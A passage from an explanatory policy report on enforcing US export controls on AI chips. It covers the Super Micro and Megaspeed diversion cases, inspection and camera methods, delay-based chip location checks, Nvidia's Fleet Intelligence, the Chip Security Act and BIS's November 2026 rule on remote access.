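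Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. His sentencing is due in September 2027, Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and has said that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Liaw's trial has been moved to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Sun's plea is strong evidence that a diversion scheme existed, but the claims against Liaw and Chang are still allegations, and no trial has tested the account of the inspections.

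The trick was not new. In late 2024 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia to look into how its products were reaching China, and Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell to spot-check buyers in Southeast Asia. According to Znews, people involved in smuggling were already telling reporters that they had found ways round Super Micro's checks, so inspectors had about a year's warning before the visit of December 2025.

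A replica that does not work should fail as soon as someone tries to switch it on. In a warehouse, the owner can say that the servers are off because they are awaiting installation, but the inspector can still test a few randomly chosen ones on a power supply. Long storage is itself suspicious, because an honest buyer of thousands of AI chips normally wants to use them. The inspector can also check an escort's identity by calling the law firm or other company the escort claims to represent, using a number the escort did not provide.

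### Cameras, video tours and return requests

A visit takes trained people away from other work for days, and the operator could start moving chips once the inspectors leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a simple remedy in which inspectors count the chips and then install cameras to make sure that the declared chips stay in the building. Countries could do this immediately, without new technology, if the host let the inspectors in.

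The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses cameras in housings that reveal tampering, and in Iraq, United Nations inspectors used remotely controlled cameras to watch stands for testing missile engines. In a data centre, Avellar and Grunewald would place each camera within view of another, so that anyone who interfered with one would appear on the other. Each camera would hold a cryptographic certificate to show which device had produced the footage. The main worry is that an operator might replace the live feed with synthetic video. Auditors can make this harder by controlling the encrypted connection themselves and asking staff to do something unexpected in front of the lens. Laser scanners could also detect movement around the racks, so that a cheating operator would have to fool both systems at once.

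Cameras are good at showing when a server leaves the hall, but they reveal little about what is inside a rack. If a replica was already in place when the cameras were installed, the footage will show no change.

In a guided video tour, an employee carries a camera through the building while the auditor gives directions. The auditor can ask the employee to hold up a code, open a particular server or show a random set of serial numbers. The tour needs no permanent equipment, so it suits a site where a warning sign has just appeared. But the operator's own staff hold the camera, and it shows only one place at a time, so someone could move a server from a rack the auditor has seen to one the auditor hasn't. Moving servers this way would be riskier if the auditor sent the camera back to earlier racks without warning.

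In a return request, BIS would select a serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would examine it and send it back. The owner would have to use an established courier, which would make it harder to send the chip secretly from another country. Meeting the deadline would suggest, but not prove, that the chip had been where it should be, because a cargo flight from southern China to Malaysia takes only a few hours. A smuggler would still have to find the right chip, remove it from a working server and get it through two sets of customs in time.

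Avellar and Grunewald argue that such requests would add little to data centres' existing work. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. The argument holds for a few requests spread over a whole country, but not for a thorough test of one site. At that rate, staff in a hall of 20,000 chips would replace about 90 a year, and the 59 requests needed to detect a 5 per cent loss would add two-thirds to that. In a hall of 2,000 chips, they would replace about nine. Return requests therefore look better suited to estimating how many chips have left Malaysia as a whole than to showing that a particular operator has kept its chips. They also require a registry of who owns each chip, and secure storage and trained staff at the embassy.

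| Method | Effectiveness, as rated by Avellar and Grunewald | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | High | Invasive | Labour and cost; covers one day |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Cannot tell a replica from a working server |
| Guided video tour | Medium | Relatively invasive | The operator's staff hold the camera |
| Return request | High | Relatively invasive | Too disruptive for a large sample at one site |

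The two researchers say that these ratings are their own judgements, not test results. "High" means they think state-backed buyers, companies hiding behind intermediaries and professional smuggling brokers would all find a method difficult to evade. The Super Micro allegations suggest that a visit deserves that rating only if the inspector switches the machines on. A trial would give the ratings a firmer basis. A cooperating operator could hide a known number of chips, and inspectors who did not know the number could try each method in turn.

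Inspectors can also combine the methods. A cheap test of location by signal delay could run all the time, an odd result could prompt a video tour, and a suspicious tour could prompt a visit. Even then, inspectors who go only where the operator directs them can miss the important building. The IAEA learned this in Iraq, where its early reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It later began to draw on a wide range of information about each country to decide what to inspect. For chips, that means looking at the company's purchases and warehouses in every country where it operates.

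### What the checks at Megaspeed found

Megaspeed is a good example of why inspectors need to count the chips. The Singapore cloud company was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia and bought more than $4.8 billion of its chips in two years, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Business Times' *Singapore bars Alice Huang, woman tied to affair with Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*. Megaspeed denies diverting any of them. Nvidia, American and Singaporean officials, and Indonesian police have all checked the company or its premises, but none has published a full count.

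In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee under oath about the company's own check of Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia. Malaysiakini's *Nvidia* reports that a team visited the site and found no evidence that chips had gone to China. But some chips were still in boxes, and Nvidia had the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look inside some of them. Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on an internal list of companies that Nvidia would not supply.

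If a site's owner may keep some boxes closed, the owner controls what the inspector can find, so an inspection that finds no violations is better described as inconclusive than as clean. The inspector should count a closed box as a failed check until someone opens it.

Nvidia was also not a neutral inspector. It stood to lose a very large customer, and Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, report that Jensen Huang had admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, formerly a top executive at Megaspeed. Nvidia still stopped supplying the company, which counts in its favour, but it may have had little choice. The timeline in The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026) dates the cutoff to June 2025, a month after the Commerce Department had asked for Nvidia's records of sales to Megaspeed.

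BIS officers made their own check on 24 June 2025, with Alice Huang present. The city-state's Ministry of Home Affairs (2026), in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang*, calls it a voluntary post-shipment verification, a check that exported goods are where the exporter declared. The American and Singaporean statements confirm the visit but do not give its result or the number of chips the officers saw.

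Singapore's police and customs service had begun a separate investigation that February. They suspect false declarations over the purchase of servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and are investigating whether the servers then went elsewhere. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role. Singapore barred her from returning. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

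The police could not settle the matter from documents in Singapore because they needed records from the country that supplied the servers and the countries that received them. The ministry complains that Super Micro gave limited cooperation and that repeated requests to American authorities brought little help. Super Micro maintains that it was responsive, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Reconciling the export records has taken the police more than a year and a half, although the step is simple in principle.

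The most striking claim comes from Indonesia and has the weakest support. The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026) cites an unnamed senior official who said that police had searched Megaspeed's local premises earlier in the year at the FBI's request and found apparently unused server racks but no GPUs. The official also alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it had then gone to China, possibly by private jet. The empty racks fit that account, but they could also mean that the chips never reached Indonesia. Singapore's ministry traces the servers in its own investigation to Malaysia.

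The United States has been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. The Commerce and Justice Departments announced no charges against it in their joint statement in November 2026 (The Legal 500, *The Megaspeed Investigation*, 2026). A week later, BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List because of a "significant risk" that it was or would become involved in diversion. BIS can make that judgement about risk without proving that any particular chip reached China.

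### Blackwell servers in a Shanghai data centre

One rack in Shanghai is better documented. In November 2026 Bloomberg found loan filings in which a Chinese company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had offered a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 restricted Blackwell Ultra chips, as collateral for 96 million yuan. Reporters entered a serial number from the filings in a public warranty database, which listed a matching model made by Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server builder.

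Gigabyte at first declined to name the buyer. It later checked the serial numbers against its records and found that it had shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Astera's *Gigabyte выяснила происхождение обнаруженных в Китае серверов Nvidia*. It had not established how the servers could have reached China.

Together these records make a strong case for diversion, though a small doubt remains because a borrower might have copied the serial number of a rack that never left Malaysia. This is less likely than diversion, since the lender had good reason to check that its collateral existed, but only someone who saw and tested the rack could rule it out. The evidence for other machines at the site is weaker. A second company's loan documents described a GB200 server and listed 32 servers with H200 chips, but gave no serial numbers for those 32, which makes them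 much harder to trace.

The records link Megaspeed to the site but do not show that it sent the rack. Shanghai Shuoyao has confirmed that it provides services to Megaspeed, and in 2024 Megaspeed used a picture of the Shanghai project when describing its largest data centre to investors. But Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware there. Gigabyte's date puts the shipment months after Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed and after the BIS visit, so even a perfect count in June 2025 could not have included this rack. Whoever bought it may have had no connection with Megaspeed.

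This kind of tracing could become routine. Loan filings, warranty claims and resale advertisements in China sometimes contain serial numbers, and a server builder can match them to its shipments in minutes. An operator could help by agreeing in advance to let its suppliers tell BIS the serial numbers of the hardware it bought. An inspector would then know which racks to ask to see first.

### Who does the counting

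BIS is too small to inspect every site that holds American chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. They think even the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for the agency for the 2027 financial year would not be enough. That money would also have to pay for much besides chip inspections.

If an inspector needs ten minutes to find a machine, read its serial number and confirm that it works, 59 checks take about ten hours and 299 take about 50, excluding travel, preparation and the report. A team trying to detect a 1 per cent loss at one site would be there for most of a week and would have to return once the stock changed.

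BIS also depends on other people's consent, and even its visit to Megaspeed was voluntary. Action may still be slow after a visit. Megaspeed was listed 17 months after the check there, although a criminal investigation may explain part of that delay.

Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose that BIS accredit private auditors. BIS would set the procedure and keep a list of approved firms. The auditors would visit sites, match serial numbers and send their findings to a BIS database, so that BIS officers could concentrate on suspicious cases. No such accreditation system existed when they published the proposal in 2026. The proposal's main attraction is scale, because a licence condition could require an audit at every large site without BIS having to employ the auditors.

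If the operator pays the auditor, a firm that reports missing chips may lose the client, and operators with something to hide will look for the most lenient firm on the list. Having the exporter pay would only partly solve this, since the exporter wants to sell more chips to the same customer. The auditors in the Super Micro case were checking on the manufacturer's behalf, yet prosecutors allege that one of them was off site enjoying entertainment paid for by the buyer. Meanwhile, according to Scannell, Sun was photographing and filming the replicas for that auditor.

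BIS could reduce the conflict of interest by collecting a fee from exporters and assigning the auditor itself, so that neither the buyer nor the seller could choose one. It could also forbid gifts, change the auditor every year and require every report to go to BIS before the operator sees it. BIS officers could also repeat a random sample of audits. If they redid 5 per cent and always recognised a false one, an auditor that falsified 20 reports would have a 64 per cent chance of being caught at least once. This would be much less work for BIS than doing all the audits, and an auditor that expected to lose its accreditation if caught would have more to fear from BIS than from an annoyed client.

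Until such a scheme exists, operators will commission their own counts. Megaspeed announced in November 2026 that it had hired an American law firm to lead a census of its GPUs and verify its compliance. The census could be accurate, but Megaspeed chose the firm, and the firm's lawyers owe their duty to Megaspeed. Anyone asked to rely on the result should find out who picked the sample, whether the inspectors switched the machines on and opened every box, and whether BIS will receive the full list of serial numbers even if some are missing.

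## Verifying chip location from a distance

Chips can be moved after an inspector counts them. A delay-based location check can help between visits, because a supplier or regulator can repeat it every hour without entering the building. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is close by.

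GPS signals rarely reach the inside of a data centre, and attackers can fake them cheaply. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, therefore favours timing over GPS.

### How a delay becomes a distance

The computer at the known place is called a landmark server. The check has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
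2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key, using the same attestation feature that an inspector can test on site.
3. The landmark checks the signature to confirm which chip replied, and measures how long the round trip took.
4. The landmark's software converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The number is new each time, so a machine elsewhere cannot replay an old answer. The distance limit is:

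speed of the signal × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 4 ms, the signal had at most 2 ms to travel each way, so the chip is within 600 km, or within about 400 km if the signal went over ordinary fibre. The chip is usually much closer than that, because cables bend, routers queue messages and the chip needs time to sign the reply. These delays loosen the limit, but it remains correct.

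### A landmark in Singapore and a site in Johor

Suppose a landmark in Singapore checks chips at a data centre in Johor, 50 km away, and gets a reply in 4 ms. Light needs only half a millisecond for the return trip through fibre, so most of the 4 ms is spent in routers and the server. The reply still rules out China, because even Hainan, in the far south of the country, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and a signal would need more than 13 ms to get there and back even in a vacuum.

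A 4 ms reply to the landmark in Singapore does not prove that the chips are in Johor. They could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, or on the Indonesian island of Batam, which is closer to the landmark than the data centre is. The reply is good evidence that an operator has kept its pledge to keep chips out of China, but an operator that has promised to keep them in one building also needs cameras or a count of the chips. The check is less useful where a barred country is nearby. Iran's coast is about 150 km from Dubai, so a 4 ms reply to a landmark in Dubai would not rule out Iran.

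| Round trip from Singapore | Limit over fibre | Limit in a vacuum | Could the chip be in Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 400 km | 600 km | No |
| 12 ms | 1,200 km | 1,800 km | No |
| 16 ms | 1,600 km | 2,400 km | Only over a link faster than fibre |
| 50 ms | 5,000 km | 7,500 km | Yes |

A slow reply is inconclusive because it has many possible causes. A 50 ms reply could come from a chip in Shanghai, or from one in Johor whose internet provider sends traffic by a roundabout route. In an extreme example from IAPS, round trips between Seoul and Shanghai averaged 356 ms, slightly longer than those between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. At fibre speed, a signal could reach a place 35,600 km away and return in 356 ms, but no two places on Earth are that far apart.

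IAPS also worked through a case with real network timings. The one-way time between a chip in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka was 4.665 ms, which put the chip within 933 km of the landmark and so outside China. If the buyer had resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the one-way time would have been 24.24 ms, and the chip could have been up to 4,848 km away. That would not have proved smuggling, but the owner would have had to explain the result.

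If signals are assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit for the honest chip in Tokyo rises to about 1,400 km, just enough to include Shanghai. This assumption is safer, because no signal can travel faster, but it leaves more honest chips under suspicion. After some experiments with real timings, IAPS thought that more than half of honest chips might not be cleared under it. More landmarks near the data centres would help, because a shorter distance leaves more room for ordinary delays.

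### What the check assumes

The secret key has to stay inside the chip. If somebody copied it, another device could answer from Malaysia while the chip worked in China. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design the key's protections to withstand an advanced attacker with physical access. A smuggler has that access. But each chip has its own key, so an attacker would have to repeat the work for every chip, which is a much greater obstacle for a cluster of 10,000 chips than for a single server.

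Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by a hardware fingerprint instead. No two GPUs are identical, and small manufacturing differences affect the order in which parts of a chip finish a race to update a shared counter. The maker would record each chip's results for many random starting numbers before selling it. A landmark could later have the chip rerun the race from one of those numbers and compare the results. The researchers tested this on 24 Nvidia H200s, with two starting numbers and ten runs of each. They identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time from one run and every time from the better of two.

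This is promising for identification but a problem for timing. Each run took about 2.9 seconds. A 1 per cent variation in that time is 29 ms, long enough for a signal to travel 2,900 km over fibre and back. Tee and Happel recognise the problem. They also want tests on many more chips, at different temperatures and after transport, and tests by people trying to cheat.

The landmark must also be trustworthy. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved the estimated position by about 700 km. Landmarks within reach of a hostile government are most at risk. Designers can limit the damage by having several landmarks measure the same chip. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a protocol designed to work even when a large share of the participants cheat. An operator's own tracking system, such as the one G42 plans, provides stronger evidence if outsiders run the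 landmarks.

The check also needs a chip that is switched on and connected. Firewalls normally block these messages, so the owner has to let them through. A chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot reply, and Avellar and Grunewald note that the check would therefore miss any diversion between export and installation. In the Super Micro case, the servers were supposedly in storage when the inspector came. A missing reply is informative only if someone keeps a register of which chips should be running, where, and from what date. An official could then ask why 800 chips that left the factory in March had still not replied in September.

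Owners may also interfere with the signal. They can slow a reply, which makes the result less precise, and a fast private link may distort location estimates that assume ordinary internet delays. The distance limit based on the speed of light is much harder to defeat than a precise estimate of position, because it does not depend on normal network conditions. Ansari argues that hardware checks should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, rather than require hardware that nobody can tamper with. A fair chance of exposure may be enough to deter a commercial operator that depends on future shipments, but a state that does not mind being caught would be harder to deter.

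### Cost, prototype and accuracy

Current Nvidia chips already have the security features needed for the check, so Nvidia could probably add it by updating their firmware, the basic software built into a chip. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The landmark estimate is based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

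The 2024 IAPS paper gave a lower estimate of under $1 million for the whole system over several years. It estimated that a few dozen servers would be enough, each costing $2,000 to $6,500 a year after installation. All these estimates come from IAPS or draw on its work, so they are not independent. But even if they are much too low, verification would still cost little compared with the chips. Spread over only 100,000 chips, $12.5 million a year is $125 per chip, whereas the servers in the Shanghai customs record cost about $33,000 per chip, assuming each held eight.

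Engineers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, using rented Google cloud servers as landmarks. Google may already do something similar with its own AI chips. Two sources told Reuters that Google's parent company tracks the chips' location to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The H100 prototype is good evidence that the exchange of messages works, but because the chip's owner cooperated, it doesn't show whether the method would work against a smuggler.

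Published accuracy figures come from research on locating ordinary machines on the internet. An unsigned implementation note, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites a European study that located machines to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks, and an American study that achieved similar precision using 450. IAPS gives a wider range for such methods, from roughly 10 km to 1,000 km. Europe and the United States have dense networks, so these results may not carry over to Southeast Asia, where some providers route domestic traffic through other countries. With an error of 100 km, a verifier could still distinguish Johor from Shanghai, but could easily place a chip in Singapore when it is actually in Johor.

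Those studies estimated a position, which takes more work than setting a limit. The landmarks first measure delays among themselves to establish how delay relates to distance on the local network. Each then contacts the target repeatedly, typically 20 times, and keeps only the fastest reply, because congestion can only add delay. The software uses the distances from several landmarks to calculate the region where the machine probably is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests comparing the result with the route that the messages took through the network. If the timing points to Malaysia but the route runs through Guangzhou, the mismatch warrants investigation.

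### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has built a version of the check into Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool introduced in December 2025. The customer installs a program that reports the health, integrity and inventory of its GPUs. The tool also estimates their location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia made it optional and planned it first for Blackwell chips, but was looking at ways to support older generations. The company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in but did not say whether it would help against smuggling, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

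On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for overseas neoclouds, which must use it to verify which chips they have, and where, for audits by the Commerce Department. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

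Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had computing power equal to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. Even if all 100,000 GPUs were B200s, they would make up little more than 1 per cent of that total, and a smaller share of today's larger stock.

Reports also differ on who has to install the tool. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* refers to "non-US" neoclouds, while Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* refers to neocloud customers outside the United States. Only the second wording would cover an American neocloud renting a hall in Johor. Neither covers a telecommunications company that buys chips for its own use or a reseller with servers in a warehouse, although smugglers have relied heavily on resellers.

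Fleet Intelligence is most useful against an operator that installs its chips and later moves them. A smuggler who sends chips straight to China has no reason to install the tool. The tool also cannot detect a forbidden rental, because a chip in Johor has the same location whoever is using it.

### Who sees the data, and what follows a failed check

The operator sees its own data, Nvidia runs the servers that measure the delays, and BIS officials can verify chips during an audit. BIS therefore depends on measurements by a company that wants to keep selling to the customer under audit. Nvidia's visit to Megaspeed had the same weakness. BIS could rely less on Nvidia by renting a few servers of its own and repeating the check on a random sample of chips. A dozen servers would be enough for the main data-centre regions and would cost $300,000 a year, at $25,000 each.

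Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalty will be when a chip fails the location check, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. It could stop supplying the customer, as it did with Megaspeed, but has not publicly committed to doing so.

A workable procedure has to allow for false alarms. If 1 per cent of correctly located chips reply slowly on any given day, a site with 5,000 of them will have about 50 failures daily. Requiring three failures in a row would eliminate almost all of these false alarms if the failures were independent. But a broken cable can slow replies from every chip in the building for a week, so the pattern of failures matters as well as the number. If a whole hall slows down at once, the network is the likely cause. If the 16 chips in two servers stop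 responding while those around them respond normally, someone should ask to see those servers.

An operator that offers location checks as assurance should state in its pledge how often each chip must respond, how many days it may go without responding, and who will tell BIS when it exceeds that limit. The pledge should also commit the operator to a video tour or a visit within a fixed time, and let the supplier withhold further shipments until someone has found the missing chips. Without such terms, the operator can blame every failed check on a network fault.

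### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of chip verification compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a companion bill from Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. Eastland reports that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include the act in the annual defence bill, and that his was the last consent needed. As of 5 December, both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

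Huizenga (2026) offered a detailed text in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, and Eastland's sources described the later changes to the bills as minimal. The June text would give the Commerce Department 210 days to report on suitable methods and a year to issue a final rule. After that, advanced AI chips going abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether anyone has diverted them to a country of concern. If the bill becomes law this month, the rule would be due by December 2027.

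The act would not necessarily require tracking, because the June text also accepts regular on-site audits or inventories, and statements from an American-headquartered company that it controls the chips and can account for all of them. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. A large American cloud company might therefore only have to submit a statement about its chips in Malaysia, while a local neocloud might need its chips to respond to a landmark server.

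The June text leaves the department to decide whether the final rule should also require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations, after a reasonable time for repairs. Without that duty, a company with a working mechanism could keep bad results to itself. The requirement for a mechanism would apply when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it would probably not cover chips already installed in Johor or Riyadh unless they changed hands.

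### Objections and replies

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course comply, though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment about this. The dispute over feasibility matters less now that Nvidia requires some of its own customers to use a location check. Deadlines may still be tight, because major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. However, the June text does not direct the department to require physical changes for location checks, and IAPS thought a software version could take as little as six months.

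Supporters can answer privacy concerns by pointing out that the timing exchange reveals only a chip's identity and rough distance, not the data it is processing. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from an advocacy group that supports the bill, adds that companies would keep the location data to themselves unless they had credible evidence of diversion. But the June text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current end user of every covered chip abroad, and would require companies in the supply chain to provide the information. American officials may therefore learn how many chips a foreign operator has and who uses them, which could be commercially sensitive. The text does direct the department to work out how the rules would apply in countries with strict privacy or data-localisation laws.

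Critics, including the Center for Cybersecurity Policy in *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*, also expect new security holes. Any program that exchanges messages with the outside world gives attackers another target. Lava found the Nvidia chips at China Telecom through such a program. Supporters reply that the June text does not direct the department to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. That limits the rule but cannot prevent careless installation. The risk looks manageable if the program only signs a number, and it grows if the program also collects performance data and accepts commands. For sites that keep their chips offline for security, CAIS Action Fund suggests on-site audits instead.

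Foreign buyers may worry more that Washington could switch their chips off. Nvidia has campaigned against "kill switches", and China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned the company about back doors, which Nvidia denies having. The supporters are right about this bill, because the check can locate a chip but cannot disable it, and the June text does not direct the department to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. But Foster has announced a stricter proposal for 2027, under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and have to verify it before connecting. IAPS also discussed disabling or slowing chips whose location nobody could confirm. A buyer planning a data centre that will run for ten years therefore has reason to consider future laws as well as this bill.

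Trade groups warn that mandatory tracking would discourage export deals and drive customers to Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, has opposed the bill on competitiveness grounds. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the question of whether controls embedded in chips would preserve or erode foreign trust in American technology.

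Supporters expect location verification to increase sales. If BIS could see that chips had stayed in Malaysia, it could approve more of them and would have less need to restrict the whole country. CNAS recommended in 2025 that chip designers give owners a way to prove that their chips were not in China, which an honest operator might welcome. The June text would require the Commerce Department to recommend any changes that could make the rules more flexible for chips with these mechanisms, but it does not promise buyers easier access.

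Neither side has much evidence about what buyers will do, because compulsory checks are so new. The first useful evidence may come from the neoclouds that now have to install Fleet Intelligence. Huawei's chips are still well behind Nvidia's, so most of these companies will probably accept a location check to keep their supply. They would have more reason to refuse if Chinese chips caught up. The June text allows for this and would let the department waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and enough foreign chips were available without such checks.

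## Finding out who uses the computing power

A Chinese company can rent every chip in a Johor data centre without moving any of them, so checks on the chips' location would not reveal the rental. An inspector would find all the chips in the racks, and each would respond to a landmark server in Singapore within milliseconds. According to Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*, the developer whose engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 had rented about 300 servers there, or roughly 2,400 chips at eight per server. The engineers carried 80 terabytes of training data in their suitcases because sending it over the internet could have taken months. As a result, the site's network logs probably would not have shown a large transfer from China either.

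The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that capacity rented abroad would make up about 24 per cent of China's computing power by the end of that year and 31 per cent by the end of 2027. About three-quarters of that capacity was in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

### The law before November 2026

BIS advised in January 2009 that renting out computing capacity fell outside the EAR, and it reaffirmed that advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted some rentals, but BIS abandoned it in May 2025. National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster* (2025) concluded that once the rule was formally rescinded, no US export control would restrict renting computing power.

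Some narrower limits did exist. BIS could forbid Chinese users as a condition of a chip licence. American citizens and companies could need a licence to help train a model for a company from an arms-embargoed country if they knew the work would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, as Avellar and Grunewald explain. But a Malaysian provider with no American staff and no such licence condition on its chips had little reason to think it was barred from renting them to Alibaba.

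### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released its interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on 16 November 2026. An interim final rule has legal force while the agency is still collecting comments, and this one took effect on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight. A 90-day delay applies only to data centres that were already serving the companies the rule covers, although some press reports said it applied to the whole rule.

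The main provision is a new § 744.24 of the EAR. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows the data centre gives or will give covered companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP ratings of all the chips concerned. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a Group D:5 country such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS will decide applications case by case, and exporters cannot use licence exceptions.

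The test applies to the data centre as a whole. If a site in Johor already provides a Chinese company with more than 12 million TPP, a supplier that knows this needs a licence to send even one replacement server for a Malaysian hospital's account. One large Chinese contract can therefore delay deliveries to every other customer in the building.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's computing among several connected sites, because the rule also covers "linked data centers". These use a network to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". National Law Review points out that the link can be purely digital.

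The control also covers indirect use. According to Holland & Knight, BIS wrote that it applies to a data centre whose customer is outside the embargoed countries but trains or helps to train AI models for a covered company, or provides models to it. A Japanese developer that rents chips in Thailand and supplies a model to a firm in Shanghai could be such a customer. An operator with a customer like this should ask BIS how much of its capacity counts towards the limit.

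"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can "know" that a Chinese company will use the chips without having proof. The supplier must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers, and must be able to give that information to BIS. If the data centre refuses to answer or cannot, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

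The duty continues after delivery. When a data centre changes from a permitted use to a forbidden one, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer that needs authorisation, even if the current owner of the chips had no part in importing them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that a supplier shipping without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement in writing. An operator that has received the warning will find it hard to claim that it didn't know about the requirement.

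Data centres that were already over the limit when the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and content. The data centre must provide the computing power only for such a system, and BIS must receive details including the customer, the TPP and the checks made. A system that also generates text, images, video or code does not qualify. Katten has found that the exemption is inconsistent with BIS's introduction to the rule, which states that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence. Anyone planning to rely on the exemption should get an answer from BIS first.

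A separate rule requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. Even the supplier of a Malaysian company that serves only Malaysian customers now needs one. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports each month on the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the destination, according to National Law Review (2026). The exemption does not extend to § 744.24. An American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a country licence, but its supplier still needs authorisation if the site will give a Chinese customer more than 12 million TPP.

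### How many chips make 12 million

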